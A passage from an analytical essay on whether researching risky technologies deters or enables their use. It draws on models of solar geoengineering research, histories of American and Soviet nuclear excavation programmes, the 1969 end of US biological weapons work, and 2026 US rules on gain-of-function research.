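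Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, started from a fear closer to the critics' own, that later generations will be too ready to use the technology they inherit. In their model, the current generation decides whether to pay for the technology and how far to cut emissions. Chance then determines how sensitive the climate is to carbon, and the future generation decides how much to deploy, with a bias that makes it ignore some fraction of the side effects. Goeschl and colleagues mention possible reasons for this bias, including panic in an emergency, a lobby that grew up around the research, and a real change in values once the technology is familiar.

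In this model, research always produces a working technology, and nobody can deploy the technology without that research. These assumptions make non-use the default, so research can only increase the chance of use. Whether the extra use does good remains an open question.

If successors are unbiased and research is cheap, developing the technology can be worthwhile as insurance against a very sensitive climate. As successors become more biased, the current generation will pay less for the research, and beyond some point it does better to refuse. One set of numbers that Goeschl and colleagues use includes a one-in-ten chance that warming does four times the usual damage. With these numbers, their equations give a total expected cost of 0.565 without the technology, counting emission cuts, climate damage and side effects. With the technology, the cost falls to 0.524 if successors are unbiased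 but rises to 0.819 if they ignore side effects completely, even if the research is free. The break-even point is a bias of about 41 per cent.

Quaas and colleagues say that refusal in this model requires both a strong bias and expensive research. With these numbers, a strong bias alone is enough. This makes the model a better formal case for the slippery slope than Corollary 1, because the successors deploy the technology when the current generation would not want them to.

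Another, less expected result of the model is that the current generation can respond to a moderate bias by developing the technology and cutting emissions more, which leaves its successors less reason to deploy it. With the same numbers and a bias of 30 per cent, emission cuts prevent 57.5 per cent of the projected rise in atmospheric carbon, compared with 56.5 per cent if the technology did not exist. This assumes that the current generation foresees the bias and is willing to pay to counteract it. The case for or against research depends on how large the bias would really be, which the model does not estimate.

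### Putting a price on research

*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) adds solar geoengineering to DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and climate, to estimate the value of knowing how well the method works. Cutting that uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, while a large research programme would cost around $2 billion.

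They treat lock-in and excessive reliance on geoengineering as forms of overconfidence. Setting policy for a century or more in the belief that the method works perfectly, when it actually works poorly, would cost about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake would cost about $95 trillion. In a further calculation, overconfidence that lasts until 2050 costs at most $1.9 trillion, while a moratorium on deployment until then costs about $10 trillion.

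These figures are weaker evidence against the slippery slope than they look. Harding and colleagues consider five possible levels of effectiveness, and even at the lowest the method can cut global climate damage by 45 per cent. In every case, the best policy involves substantial deployment by 2100. In the terms of the earlier example, the default is use and the technology is never harmful to the world as a whole, so ignoring bad news can't do very much harm. The comparison with a moratorium also assumes that perfect information arrives in 2050 and the overconfidence immediately disappears, whereas Gardiner and Lin fear an attachment to the technology that survives bad news.

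### Rivals, lobbies, secrecy and unclear findings

All of these models have a single decision-maker at a time. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that when several countries are involved, less uncertainty could do harm, for instance by making one country confident enough to deploy the technology alone.

Heyen (2015), in *Strategic Conflicts on the Horizon*, modelled two countries that want different amounts of cooling from a technology that both can use once either has developed it. If deployment is cheap, the country that wants more cooling sets the temperature for both. Economists call this country a free-driver. Suppose one country wants 1 degree of cooling, the other wants 3, and deployment costs nothing. Both get 3 degrees, and the more cautious country ends up worse off than if nobody had developed the technology. In Heyen's model, this happens whenever the free-driver wants more than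 twice as much cooling as the other country. The cautious country would then be willing to pay for "counter-R&D" to block the research. If the gap is even wider, the free-driver may spend more on the research than the technology could be worth to the two countries together.

Fear of side effects may now be holding back countries that might otherwise deploy solar geoengineering alone. According to *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022), countries acting alone deploy less when they believe the method is riskier, so research that reduced the perceived risk would weaken this restraint. But in the same model, a lower perceived risk also makes agreements between countries more stable. Open-ended research might just as easily make the method look more dangerous.

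None of these models has a lobby that influences the research itself. *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019) comes closer. In its model, a funder decides how long research continues, and the public decides what to do. In the paper's example, the public will pay to limit climate change only if it is at least two-thirds sure that people are causing it, but the funder would prefer action at a lower level of confidence. Once the public is two-thirds sure, a patient funder continues the research, while an impatient one stops it because further findings might change the public's mind.

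A research constituency could use the same tactic. In the example with *q* = 0.5, if evidence arrives gradually, the constituency could publish everything but end the research as soon as confidence in the technology's safety reaches 0.625, the point at which a sensible user is willing to go ahead. This happens 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, the research continues until it proves the technology harmful. The chance of harmful use is now 30 per cent, and expected damage is back at 100, the same as with no research. The research loses all its value because an interested party chose when to stop, even though the findings are all honest and the user acts sensibly on them.

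Secrecy also changes the results. Quaas and colleagues assume that later generations learn whatever earlier ones find out, and Heyen assumes that knowledge spreads freely between countries. But if a country keeps a finding of harm secret at *q* = 0.8, the finding protects only that country, because a neighbour that never hears of it will go ahead with the technology.

Research may also be unreliable. Suppose a study in the *q* = 0.5 case gives the right answer four times out of five. A user who trusts it reduces expected damage only to 86, compared with 70 for a perfect study, and has a 10 per cent chance of using a harmful technology by mistake. A study that was right less than 62.5 per cent of the time would have no effect, because a sensible user would not use the technology even after a favourable result.

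A modest global trial of solar geoengineering might make it harder to learn how well the method works. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) modelled a planner who learns about the method by watching global temperature. A small or medium deployment offsets some of the warming, so the remaining temperature change is harder to distinguish from random variation in the weather. The planner then learns more slowly about both the method and the climate's sensitivity to carbon. Only an unrealistically large deployment would speed up learning. Kelly and colleagues did not model laboratory work or local field tests, so their result does not show whether smaller experiments would be informative.

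Most of these models treat research and deployment as separate steps. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, modelled a developer, such as an AI company, that learns both by scaling up its technology and by waiting. The developer can't reverse the scaling and may ignore some of the harm to others. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator can raise as evidence comes in. The cap works even if the developer knows more than the regulator, because a developer with private reasons for caution can still go more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise found that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks of misuse over time. A speed limit lets people learn from limited use while they can still avoid the harm of full-scale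 use, but only if the regulator can enforce it on everyone able to scale up the technology.

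## Programme histories: digging with nuclear explosives in the United States and the Soviet Union

A limit on how fast a technology is developed needs an enforcer outside the programme. The United States had no such enforcer when it began studying nuclear explosives as a digging tool in 1957. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the programme, had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear technology. The programme, Plowshare, closed in 1977 without digging a harbour or a canal. The Soviet Union started later, set off far more explosions and put several uses into regular practice.

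### A harbour in Alaska

The idea took hold after Egypt closed the Suez Canal in 1956. Physicists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, calculated that 520 nuclear explosions could cut a rival canal across Israel, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Nobody pursued that plan, but the laboratory held a conference on civilian uses of nuclear explosives in February 1957, and the AEC set up Plowshare that June, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. The programme's best-known advocate was Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb who soon became the laboratory's director.

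Plowshare is a fair test of the claim that research deters use, because the explosives already existed. The government could have used them for digging without first studying the effects, and in 1958 it planned something close to that. Project Chariot would have blasted a harbour out of the coast at Cape Thompson, in north-west Alaska, with bombs totalling 2.4 megatons (equivalent to 2.4 million tons of TNT, or about 160 Hiroshima bombs). Ice would have closed the harbour for nine months of the year. Distillations reports that Teller struggled to give any reason for the project except to prove that it could be done.

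The plan included no ecological assessment. Biologists at the University of Alaska objected, and in 1959 opponents persuaded the AEC to pay for a survey of the region, which grew to 42 studies. The biologists found that lichens, which have no roots and absorb what settles on them, had been collecting fallout from weapons tests around the world. Caribou ate the lichens, and the local Inupiat ate the caribou. Ground Truth Alaska's *Project Chariot* explains that strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, became more concentrated at each step. People near the proposed site therefore already carried unusually high levels of it.

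This gave the opponents evidence from work the AEC itself had funded. According to ENR's *From the Minds of Science-Fiction Authors to the Desks of Design Firms*, three of the scientists lost their jobs, but several passed their concerns to the environmentalist Barry Commoner, who spread them among other scientists. The AEC had shelved the project by 1962 but never formally cancelled it.

Research only partly explains why Chariot did not go ahead. The people of Point Hope, an Inupiat village about 50 kilometres from the site, had already organised against the harbour and told AEC officials of their opposition in March 1960. They knew that fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had forced Pacific islanders from their homes six years earlier. Chariot's backers wanted to learn how to dig the harbour, and only outside pressure made them study the likely effects on caribou, the research that hurt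 the project. Research also did some damage. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in 1962 scientists had secretly buried in Alaska about seven tonnes of soil contaminated with fallout from a Nevada explosion.

### What the crater tests measured

A cratering test had to measure both how big a hole the explosion left and how much radioactivity escaped. A shallow explosion throws out radioactive debris along with the rock, while a deep one traps the debris but lets the rock fall back into the hole. To compare explosions of different sizes, engineers divide the explosion's depth in metres by its yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4. On this scaling, a crater twice as wide and twice as deep takes about ten times as much explosive.

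The largest American excavation test, Sedan, took place in Nevada in July 1962. Livermore buried a 104-kiloton device at 194 metres, a scaled depth of about 49. The explosion moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 390 metres across and 100 metres deep. Sulky, a later and much smaller test in hard rock, had a scaled depth of 55 and produced only a mound of broken rock. A small increase in scaled depth could be enough to prevent a crater from forming, though the two tests were in different ground.

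Sedan succeeded as an excavation, but its dust cloud left detectable radioactivity as far away as Illinois, and health officials in Utah found radioactive iodine in milk. The AEC replied that the iodine would soon decay, and concluded from the low radiation on the crater floor that nuclear earth-moving was safe. Others concluded from the fallout that it was not. ENR links the end of Chariot to a Nevada test that same month whose dust travelled much further than predicted. That description fits Sedan, although the magazine calls the test above-ground.

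Livermore responded by trying to reduce the fallout. A hydrogen bomb needs a small fission explosion to set it off, and fission produces much of the dangerous fallout. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke 1998), a technical history by a former Livermore scientist that also covers Plowshare, reports nine tests between 1963 and 1970 to develop a cleaner explosive. By the end of that work, each explosive would release less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. The programme that measured the fallout also found a way to reduce it, as one would expect of a research team that wants its technology to succeed.

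Three more crater tests followed in 1968. Cabriolet, in January, was a 2.2-kiloton explosion in hard, dry rock. Buggy, in March, used five 1.1-kiloton explosives in a row, 46 metres apart, to see whether their craters would join into a trench. Schooner, in December, was a 30-kiloton explosion in wet rock, and its radioactivity spread beyond the test site. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of a US government report, says this release led officials to approve no more crater tests.

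### The canal commission changes its mind

The 1968 tests were preparation for a sea-level canal to replace the one in Panama. Engineers estimated that the canal would take about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons, an average of 480 kilotons each, which is more than four times the yield of Sedan. Fallout predictions implied that people would have to leave an area of 16,000 square kilometres for the whole operation and several months afterwards. According to Pell, this might have displaced up to 30,000 people.

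In 1964 Congress created a commission of five to study the canal. Keiner (2020), in *Deep Cut*, a history of the project, follows the commissioners through their meetings. Several began as enthusiasts for nuclear digging, which promised enormous savings. Then surveyors found clay shale, an unstable rock, along much of the preferred nuclear route. The sides of a deep cut through it might slide into the canal. Ernest Graves, an army engineer who worked at Livermore, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the physicists had not considered whether the explosions would leave a clean, deep ditch until the engineers arrived and immediately raised the question. In July 1970 commissioner Raymond Hill told his colleagues that "we proved the opposite of what we expected".

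The AEC and Livermore had the same evidence but did not change their minds. John Kelly, an AEC official, was appalled by the negative tone of the commission's draft report. In March 1970 he told the commissioners that Soviet scientists had seen no problem with clay shale, because an explosion squeezed the water out and left the slopes firmer. Hill answered that no such slope had stood long enough for anyone to know.

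The final report, in December 1970, advised the government not to base canal policy on nuclear excavation and recommended a canal dug by ordinary means for $2.88 billion. Its objection was technical. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the commission called the method unproven but thought the political obstacles could probably be overcome if it worked.

Two bodies in the same country assessed the same rock in the same year and disagreed. One difference was that the AEC had more to lose. Plowshare was its own programme, while the commission, as Keiner points out, was a temporary body with no public constituency. The commission could reject nuclear excavation without threatening its own future.

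Although the commissioners were independent, they were not open to every finding. Marine biologists warned that a sea-level canal would let species cross between the oceans, with unpredictable results. The commissioners treated the lack of proof as reassuring and called the ecological risk acceptable, even though they had treated a lack of proof as a reason to hold back on nuclear digging. They also did not tell Panama about the discovery of the clay shale, because Panama was negotiating with the United States over the canal. One commissioner, Kenneth Fields, wanted a further 170-kiloton crater test, partly so that Panama would believe the Americans had a nuclear alternative in Colombia. The Nixon administration let the season for that test pass without holding it.

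### Why the Americans stopped

Of the causes, measured fallout is the one that research most clearly produced. Calculation alone could not have shown how far the dust from Sedan or Schooner would travel. The Palanquin test in 1965 sent debris about 2,500 metres into the air, and the cloud nearly drifted into Canada.

That mattered legally because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids any nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where it takes place. The treaty came out of negotiations over weapons tests, not out of Plowshare. But without the measurements, the AEC could have kept assuring everyone that digging a canal would comply. Even the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said during ratification that a canal through a small country would require renegotiating the treaty.

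Public opposition had several sources. The Chariot studies and the radioactive iodine in Utah's milk both contributed to it. But in Pennsylvania, Columbia Gas met fierce resistance to Project Ketch, a plan to create underground gas storage with a single nuclear explosion, before anyone had tested anything there. Opponents gathered 4,600 signatures, and the company withdrew within three months of a heated public meeting in April 1968. A professor who attended attributed the objections to "fear of the unknown". By then Americans had experienced two decades of nuclear testing and the environmental movement was growing, and some would have opposed Ketch whatever Plowshare had found.

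Cost and the loss of customers came from the programme's last line of work, which used explosions deep underground to crack rock and release natural gas. The AEC and its industrial partners tried it three times:

- **Gasbuggy (1967)** increased gas production at its site in New Mexico six to eight times over, but left the gas contaminated with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.
- **Rulison (1969)** produced about six years' worth of the region's usual output in a month, again with tritium in it.
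- **Rio Blanco (1973)** used three explosions in one well. Pell reports that the cavities failed to join up and that strontium-90 turned up in the gas.

The companies never sold any of the gas. Pell says the AEC would not allow the sale of Rulison's gas, while Distillations says officials called it safe and the public refused it. Nordyke puts the expected dose to consumers below one per cent of natural background radiation. A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site puts total spending on the gas tests at about $82 million, and estimates that 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that sum. The experiments therefore proved that the method released gas and that the companies could not make money from it, neither of which a feasibility study could have proved.

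None of this stopped Plowshare quickly. Crater tests continued for more than six years after Sedan's fallout reached Utah, and work on cleaner explosives continued for two years after that. The last gas test came more than five years after Gasbuggy. The programme then continued without another explosion until 1977 (the Nevada fact sheet gives 1975). Its supporters also kept proposing new uses for it. *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011) identifies 170 projects away from the Nevada test site, including some from a sister programme on detecting underground explosions. Many never got past the planning stage.

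This history partly supports critics who fear technological momentum. Researchers and their backers kept the work going for about fifteen years after the first clearly bad result. But they could not bring the technology into use, because that required a treaty, a canal commission, gas buyers and local consent, none of which they controlled. Some of their persistence was reasonable, since engineers thought they could cut the fallout and the tritium and needed more tests to find out.

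### The Soviet explosions

In 1958 the chief Soviet delegate to a conference in Geneva denounced Plowshare as a cover for weapons testing. Seven years later his government began its own programme. Nordyke counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, not including tests of the devices themselves. Soviet scientists used 39 to map the deep structure of the Earth's crust with seismic waves, and 25 to create underground storage cavities. Another 21 were meant to increase the flow of oil or gas, and five to put out burning gas wells. Others broke up ore, disposed of industrial waste or tried to make heavy elements.

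Ten of the Soviet explosions were excavation tests, and the early results resembled the American ones. In January 1965 the 140-kiloton Chagan explosion dug a crater 408 metres across in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan, which filled with water to form a reservoir. At a scaled depth (burial depth adjusted for explosive yield) of 42, about 20 per cent of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and both the United States and Japan detected it over Japan. A smaller explosion later that year, at a scaled depth of 47, released only 3.5 per cent. Soviet planners said they needed more than 50 such reservoirs, but they never modelled any others on these two craters.

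The Soviets had a more ambitious plan for a canal to carry water from the Pechora river, which flows to the Arctic, towards the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear explosives would dig the middle 65 kilometres. The state planning agency approved the canal in 1969, and in 1971 the Taiga test set off three 15-kiloton explosives in a row at its southern end. The wet ground slumped, leaving a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide but only 10 to 15 metres deep. Other countries again detected the radioactivity and protested.

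Nordyke judges that Taiga showed the method was unsuitable for that part of the route. Soviet scientists stayed optimistic, and in 1975 they presented the results abroad with a plan to proceed. Soviet diplomats then insisted that a new treaty on peaceful explosions allow the canal. The government dropped the plan only in the 1980s, after academics and officials objected mainly to moving so much Arctic water south, rather than to using nuclear explosives.

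The underground uses had better results. At one oil field, production rose about 40 per cent above earlier projections. Officials credited the seismic work with confirming some twenty gas deposits. But contamination followed some of the explosions, sometimes after a long delay:

- At the Grifon oil field near Perm, engineers fired two explosions in 1969. By 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium had begun to appear in nearby wells, and over the next decade the contamination spread to about 65 of them. Local refineries refused the oil.
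- In Siberia in 1978, the seal failed on the Kraton-3 seismic explosion, and a radioactive cloud travelled 150 kilometres over forest and tundra.
- Near Astrakhan, the programme made 15 cavities in salt between 1980 and 1984. From 1987 engineers noticed that the six empty ones were shrinking, and five of these filled with water.

At an earlier site, engineers had kept a cavity under pressure for 30 days and found it sealed. That test could not show how an empty cavity under different stresses would behave over several years. Some defects appear only with long use, and nobody saw the ones near Astrakhan until after all the explosions there.

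The Soviet programme ended in 1989 because Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear explosions to support a worldwide test ban. Its supporters remained active for a while. In 1991 weapons scientists founded a company, Chetek, that offered to destroy Russia's chemical weapons with nuclear explosions. Chetek failed to get the ban on explosions lifted for a demonstration, and it seems to have disappeared by the end of 1993.

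### Comparing the two countries

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 27 tests, 1961–1973 | 122, 1965–1988, plus device tests |
| Excavation explosions | 6 | 10 |
| Last excavation explosion | December 1968 | December 1974 |
| Harbours or canals dug | None | None |
| Uses in regular practice | None | Five |
| Main customers | Private gas companies | State ministries |

The American and Soviet programmes differed little in digging. Both made a few craters, had trouble with fallout and unstable ground, and built no canal. They differed in underground explosions, where the results were good enough to attract a customer who did not mind the drawbacks.

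Soviet officials responded to some bad results. They gave up trying to enlarge a cavity with a second explosion after it gained them little, and they never repeated a 1979 explosion meant to make a Ukrainian coal mine safer. But these were judgements about whether the method worked, made by the people using it. People outside the programme had little chance to act on findings about contamination. The government set off the coal mine explosion without telling local people, and little reliable information about the programme came out before the late 1980s. People living near Grifon had no information like that available to Inupiat hunters, who could learn what was in the caribou. The oil ministry also had no shareholders to answer to, unlike a Colorado gas company that could lose its market.

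This suggests that bad news stops a technology more reliably when outsiders can see it and at least one of them can block the project, but comparing two countries is not enough to establish that. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in its press and courts, but also in its geology, its empty land and its need for remote oil and gas, and any of these could explain why it went further. The evidence is also one-sided, because much of what Nordyke reports about Soviet radiation comes from the ministry that ran the programme, and Nordyke had worked on the American one.

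The two programmes were also connected. Nordyke thinks the Soviet weapons minister certainly knew about Plowshare, and that rivalry with the American canal may have inspired the Soviet one. Kelly used Soviet assurances about clay shale to defend Plowshare. American research may therefore have made Soviet use more likely while discouraging American use. Other governments followed the programmes too. India took part in international technical meetings on peaceful nuclear explosions in the early 1970s, and in 1974 it described its first nuclear test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

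## Programme histories: biological weapons, enhanced pathogens and mirror life

The American biological weapons programme ended in 1969 even though its field trials had gone well, whereas nuclear excavation ended after its tests kept revealing faults. Over 27 years, the programme's research had led to factories and a stockpile, much as critics of such research would predict. But President Nixon gave up the weapons before the United States had used them in war.

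### A weapon that worked

The United States began work on biological weapons in 1942, later than Britain and Canada. In *Biological warfare*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology of a popular history of the programme, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker writes that "bureaucratic momentum" and fear of a covert attack kept it going after the war. The military opened a production plant in 1953 and ran large trials on land and at sea. By the late 1960s it had stockpiled a variety of weapons, some meant to kill and others to make people too ill to fight.

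When Nixon announced the end of the programme on 25 November 1969, he described biological weapons as unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and said they could cause global epidemics. If that was his real reason, research had deterred use by revealing a danger to the user. Tucker calls Nixon's claims "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions and could threaten whole cities. Nothing in the American stockpile spread from person to person, so the weapons could not have started a global epidemic.

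Tucker finds it more plausible that Nixon gave up biological weapons to discourage poorer countries from adopting them. American planners feared that those countries would see the weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. By giving them up, Nixon signalled, misleadingly, that the weapons were not worth having.

### The review of 1969

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a summary of declassified papers, shows that the 1969 US review began for political reasons. In April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a study because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons. That summer a panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending all offensive biological work and destroying the stocks. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged the same steps on Henry Kissinger,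 the national security adviser.

Officials debated the biological weapons programme on 30 October, in a meeting recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep the full capability. Their representative, Admiral Vannoy, warned that if a treaty sharply limited nuclear arms, the country might face Soviet biological weapons with nothing to match them. State Department officials intended to oppose the Chiefs, and most of the others at the meeting wanted to keep only research. By mid-November the Chiefs had also lost the support of Laird, their civilian head, who favoured research for defence alone.

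Participants at the meeting disagreed about how well the weapons worked. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, said there was little data for judging their effect even in an attack on an island. He doubted that commanders would often choose them, because victims take days to fall ill and people respond unpredictably. Kissinger summed up the case against the lethal weapons by saying that they were too slow for retaliation and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. Everyone agreed that a state could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones.

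Tucker's claim that biological weapons can kill civilians effectively is well supported, but such weapons can still be of little use to an army. McRae's doubts about their use on the battlefield gave some support to Nixon's description of them as "unpredictable", although the talk of global epidemics did not fit the American stockpile.

Outside the government, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also warned of the danger of a cheap weapon. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting the programme's headquarters in 1963 as a consultant to the US arms control agency. An officer told him that biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that the last thing the United States should want was "a super cheap strategic weapon" that anybody could have. He knew Kissinger from Harvard, and offered to write some papers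 for him when they ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon's election.

Meselson also wrote a paper on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only section that had mattered to the president was the one about the president's credibility. This is a second-hand memory from more than fifty years later, but it fits the rest of the record. Tucker thinks Nixon also wanted to deflect criticism of the war in Vietnam, where American forces were using herbicides and tear gas.

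Research led to renunciation partly by proving that the weapons worked. Nobody needs to fear that other countries will copy a useless weapon, and the American programme had produced the best evidence that these weapons were effective and cheap. But Meselson had his argument by 1963, a year before one of the largest series of sea trials, so the later trials may have added little to it. The argument was also persuasive only because the United States already had nuclear weapons. A government without them could read the same results as a reason to start a programme, so the renunciation was useful as a signal only if other countries did not know what the trials had found.

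### Where defence ends

Nixon's order allowed research for defence, including any offensive work that defence required. Officials at the October meeting had seen that defensive and offensive work were hard to separate. Vannoy said that testing defences required offensive weapons, and Warren Nutter, an assistant defence secretary, found it "hard to draw a line". McRae suggested leaving out engineering development, and a CIA official suggested ruling out preparation for mass production. Both proposals sensibly drew the line between research and development, but another country could check compliance only by going inside the laboratories and factories.

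Britain had proposed a biological weapons treaty that would also have banned research. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its programme, which eventually had 40 to 50 facilities.

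In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite Nixon's order. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain the Soviet decision to expand it, but they may have helped to justify continuing it.

### How the Soviet programme grew

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme's expansion largely to one scientist. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet biology was falling behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering, so he presented it as weapons research. He is reported, perhaps wrongly, to have said that the party leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

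Like the Americans, some Soviet defence officials thought their existing programme was achieving little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of it, wanted to keep it going, and Ovchinnikov's promises about genetics gave him a new argument. In Washington, by contrast, the leading scientific advisers opposed the weapons. Meselson had a university laboratory that did not need weapons money.

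The Soviet case is the closest match so far to Jamieson's fear that governments will take advice from experts who gain if a technology goes ahead. But the evidence has gaps, because the files remain closed and most of the story comes from scientists who lacked the clearance to see high-level decisions. The defector who described the memorandum from Ovchinnikov to the party leadership had only heard about it from friends.

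The programme was very hard to stop. After the defector told Britain about it in 1989, Western leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish it and dismiss the officials who ran it, but left them in their jobs. Yet in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. The people with a stake in the research had been better at keeping its funding than at turning the new science into stockpiled weapons.

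American research probably helped the Soviet effort. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet work after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before Nixon ended it in 1969. Soviet scientists learned from books by a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and apparently from technical reports that the US government had published or declassified. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, adds that the US government reclassified many documents in 2001 but could not recall copies that had circulated for more than 35 years.

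The FBI and the US Army also ran a deception campaign, using a double agent after November 1969 to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened an existing suspicion. But after interviewing former Soviet officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

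Tucker still thinks the renunciation was worthwhile, because many more states would probably have pursued these weapons without it. Nobody can test this claim, but the Soviet violation alone does not refute it, since the Soviet programme dated from 1928 and might well have continued whatever Nixon did.

### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

Civilian scientists have faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed experiments make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease.

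In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu might start a human pandemic. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from one person to another.

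In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the groups to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, much as molecular biologists had once paused work on recombinant DNA. The pause lasted about a year. During the pause, the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published both papers, including their methods, in 2012.

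Both groups hoped their results would help health officials to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare for them, and neither wanted anyone to use its virus. The claim that research deters use therefore hardly applies. The worry that research enables use is unusually strong, because a successful experiment creates the dangerous organism. It could escape from the laboratory, or somebody could repeat the published method.

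In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It acted after several accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for such proposals. Both bird flu groups later won approval to resume.

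Each time, the research restarted under closer supervision. This would be expected if the research had momentum, but also if the pauses were meant to give officials time to write rules. The 2014 pause followed accidents in other work rather than any discovery about the disputed experiments.

### The American rules in 2026

A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, at least until the new policy was ready, according to a PolicyRisk summary. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who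 had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), saw no practical reason for the delay, according to Reason (2025).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, but Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new ones consider what the research might lead to. The policy states that in some clear cases the benefits cannot outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance".

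*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news article on why the new American rules for high-risk pathogen research are controversial, describes the rules in detail. The US government will not fund seven kinds of work, including experiments that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. Agencies had until November 2026 to write detailed guidance.

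SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the rules' vague wording will cause confusion. The difficulty is partly inherent in rules based on consequences, because they require researchers to predict results that are often unknown until they run the experiment. A list of named pathogens is cruder but easier to follow.

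Drawing the line too widely is already impeding research. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports that infectious-disease experts warn the limits could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The funding ban also does not cover privately funded laboratories, and regulating those would require an act of Congress. Someone determined to do the work could therefore seek private funding or move to another country.

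### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

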